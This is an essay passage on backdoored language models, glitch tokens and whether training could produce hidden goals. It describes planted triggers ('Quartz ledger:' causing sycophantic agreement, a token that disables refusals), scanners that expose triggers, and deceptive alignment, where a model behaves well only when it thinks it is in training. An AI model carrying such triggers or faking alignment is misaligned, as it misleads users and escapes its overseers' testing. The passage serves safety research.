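Planted backdoors show, as glitch tokens do not, that a model can hold a specific, coherent rule that normal text doesn't reveal. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, its accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the backdoor was planted, and a tester looking for the phrase "would have to guess it".

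*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports similar results for a single-token trigger. The researchers trained models to stop refusing requests when the token was present. Most of the models showed no sign of this behaviour without it.

Backdoors show that a model can contain a coherent rule that normal text doesn't reveal, and glitch tokens show that strange conditional behaviour can arise without anyone planting it. Together, they suggest that ordinary training could produce a hidden rule that is both coherent and harmful, though neither is an example of this.

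Planted backdoors may also be easier to detect than unplanted ones when a tester can look inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits two weaknesses of backdoored models. These models tend to memorize the poisoned training examples, so a tester can get them to reproduce some of the examples. The trigger also causes distinctive patterns in the models' attention heads and predictions. The "Quartz ledger" paper found that a tester can read the trigger from the weights after the poisoned training.

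These traces come from a batch of examples that all teach the same trigger. An unplanted conditional might come from many scattered texts, or from no examples at all, and either way the model would have no comparable batch to memorize. Tao and colleagues found evidence of this difference in classifiers. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones. Retraining removed the natural backdoors and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the team first had to build detectors for them.

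### Unplanted conditionals and hidden goals

Some people worry less about odd replies than about a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing an aim its developers wouldn't accept. Wu and Hilton describe one version, deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behaves well only in training. To a tester, this would be a rare-input conditional, since tests would contain few convincing signs of real use. It would also be far more than that, because the model would need to recognize its situation, keep the same aim across many situations, and choose actions that further it.

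A glitch token requires none of this. It usually misbehaves because it is under-trained, meaning that training had almost no influence on how the model reads it. For a model to have a hidden goal, training would have to build and preserve the machinery for pursuing it over a great many examples. We can therefore learn little from glitch tokens about what training builds where it does have influence.

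Glitch tokens weaken one argument against hidden goals, which is that extensive testing would have exposed them. Testing on normal text missed dozens of strings that broke ChatGPT, even though nothing was concealing them. Glitch tokens don't affect other arguments, such as those about whether training would favour a hidden goal.

The glitch-token studies contain no direct evidence of such a goal. That evidence would have to show different triggers leading the model towards the same outcome, and the model trying another route when the first one failed. The closest case in tone is " petertodd", which GPT-3 portrayed as a tyrant bent on ruling the world. But the model was telling stories about a character, often when prompted to, and nobody observed it taking any step towards the character's aims.
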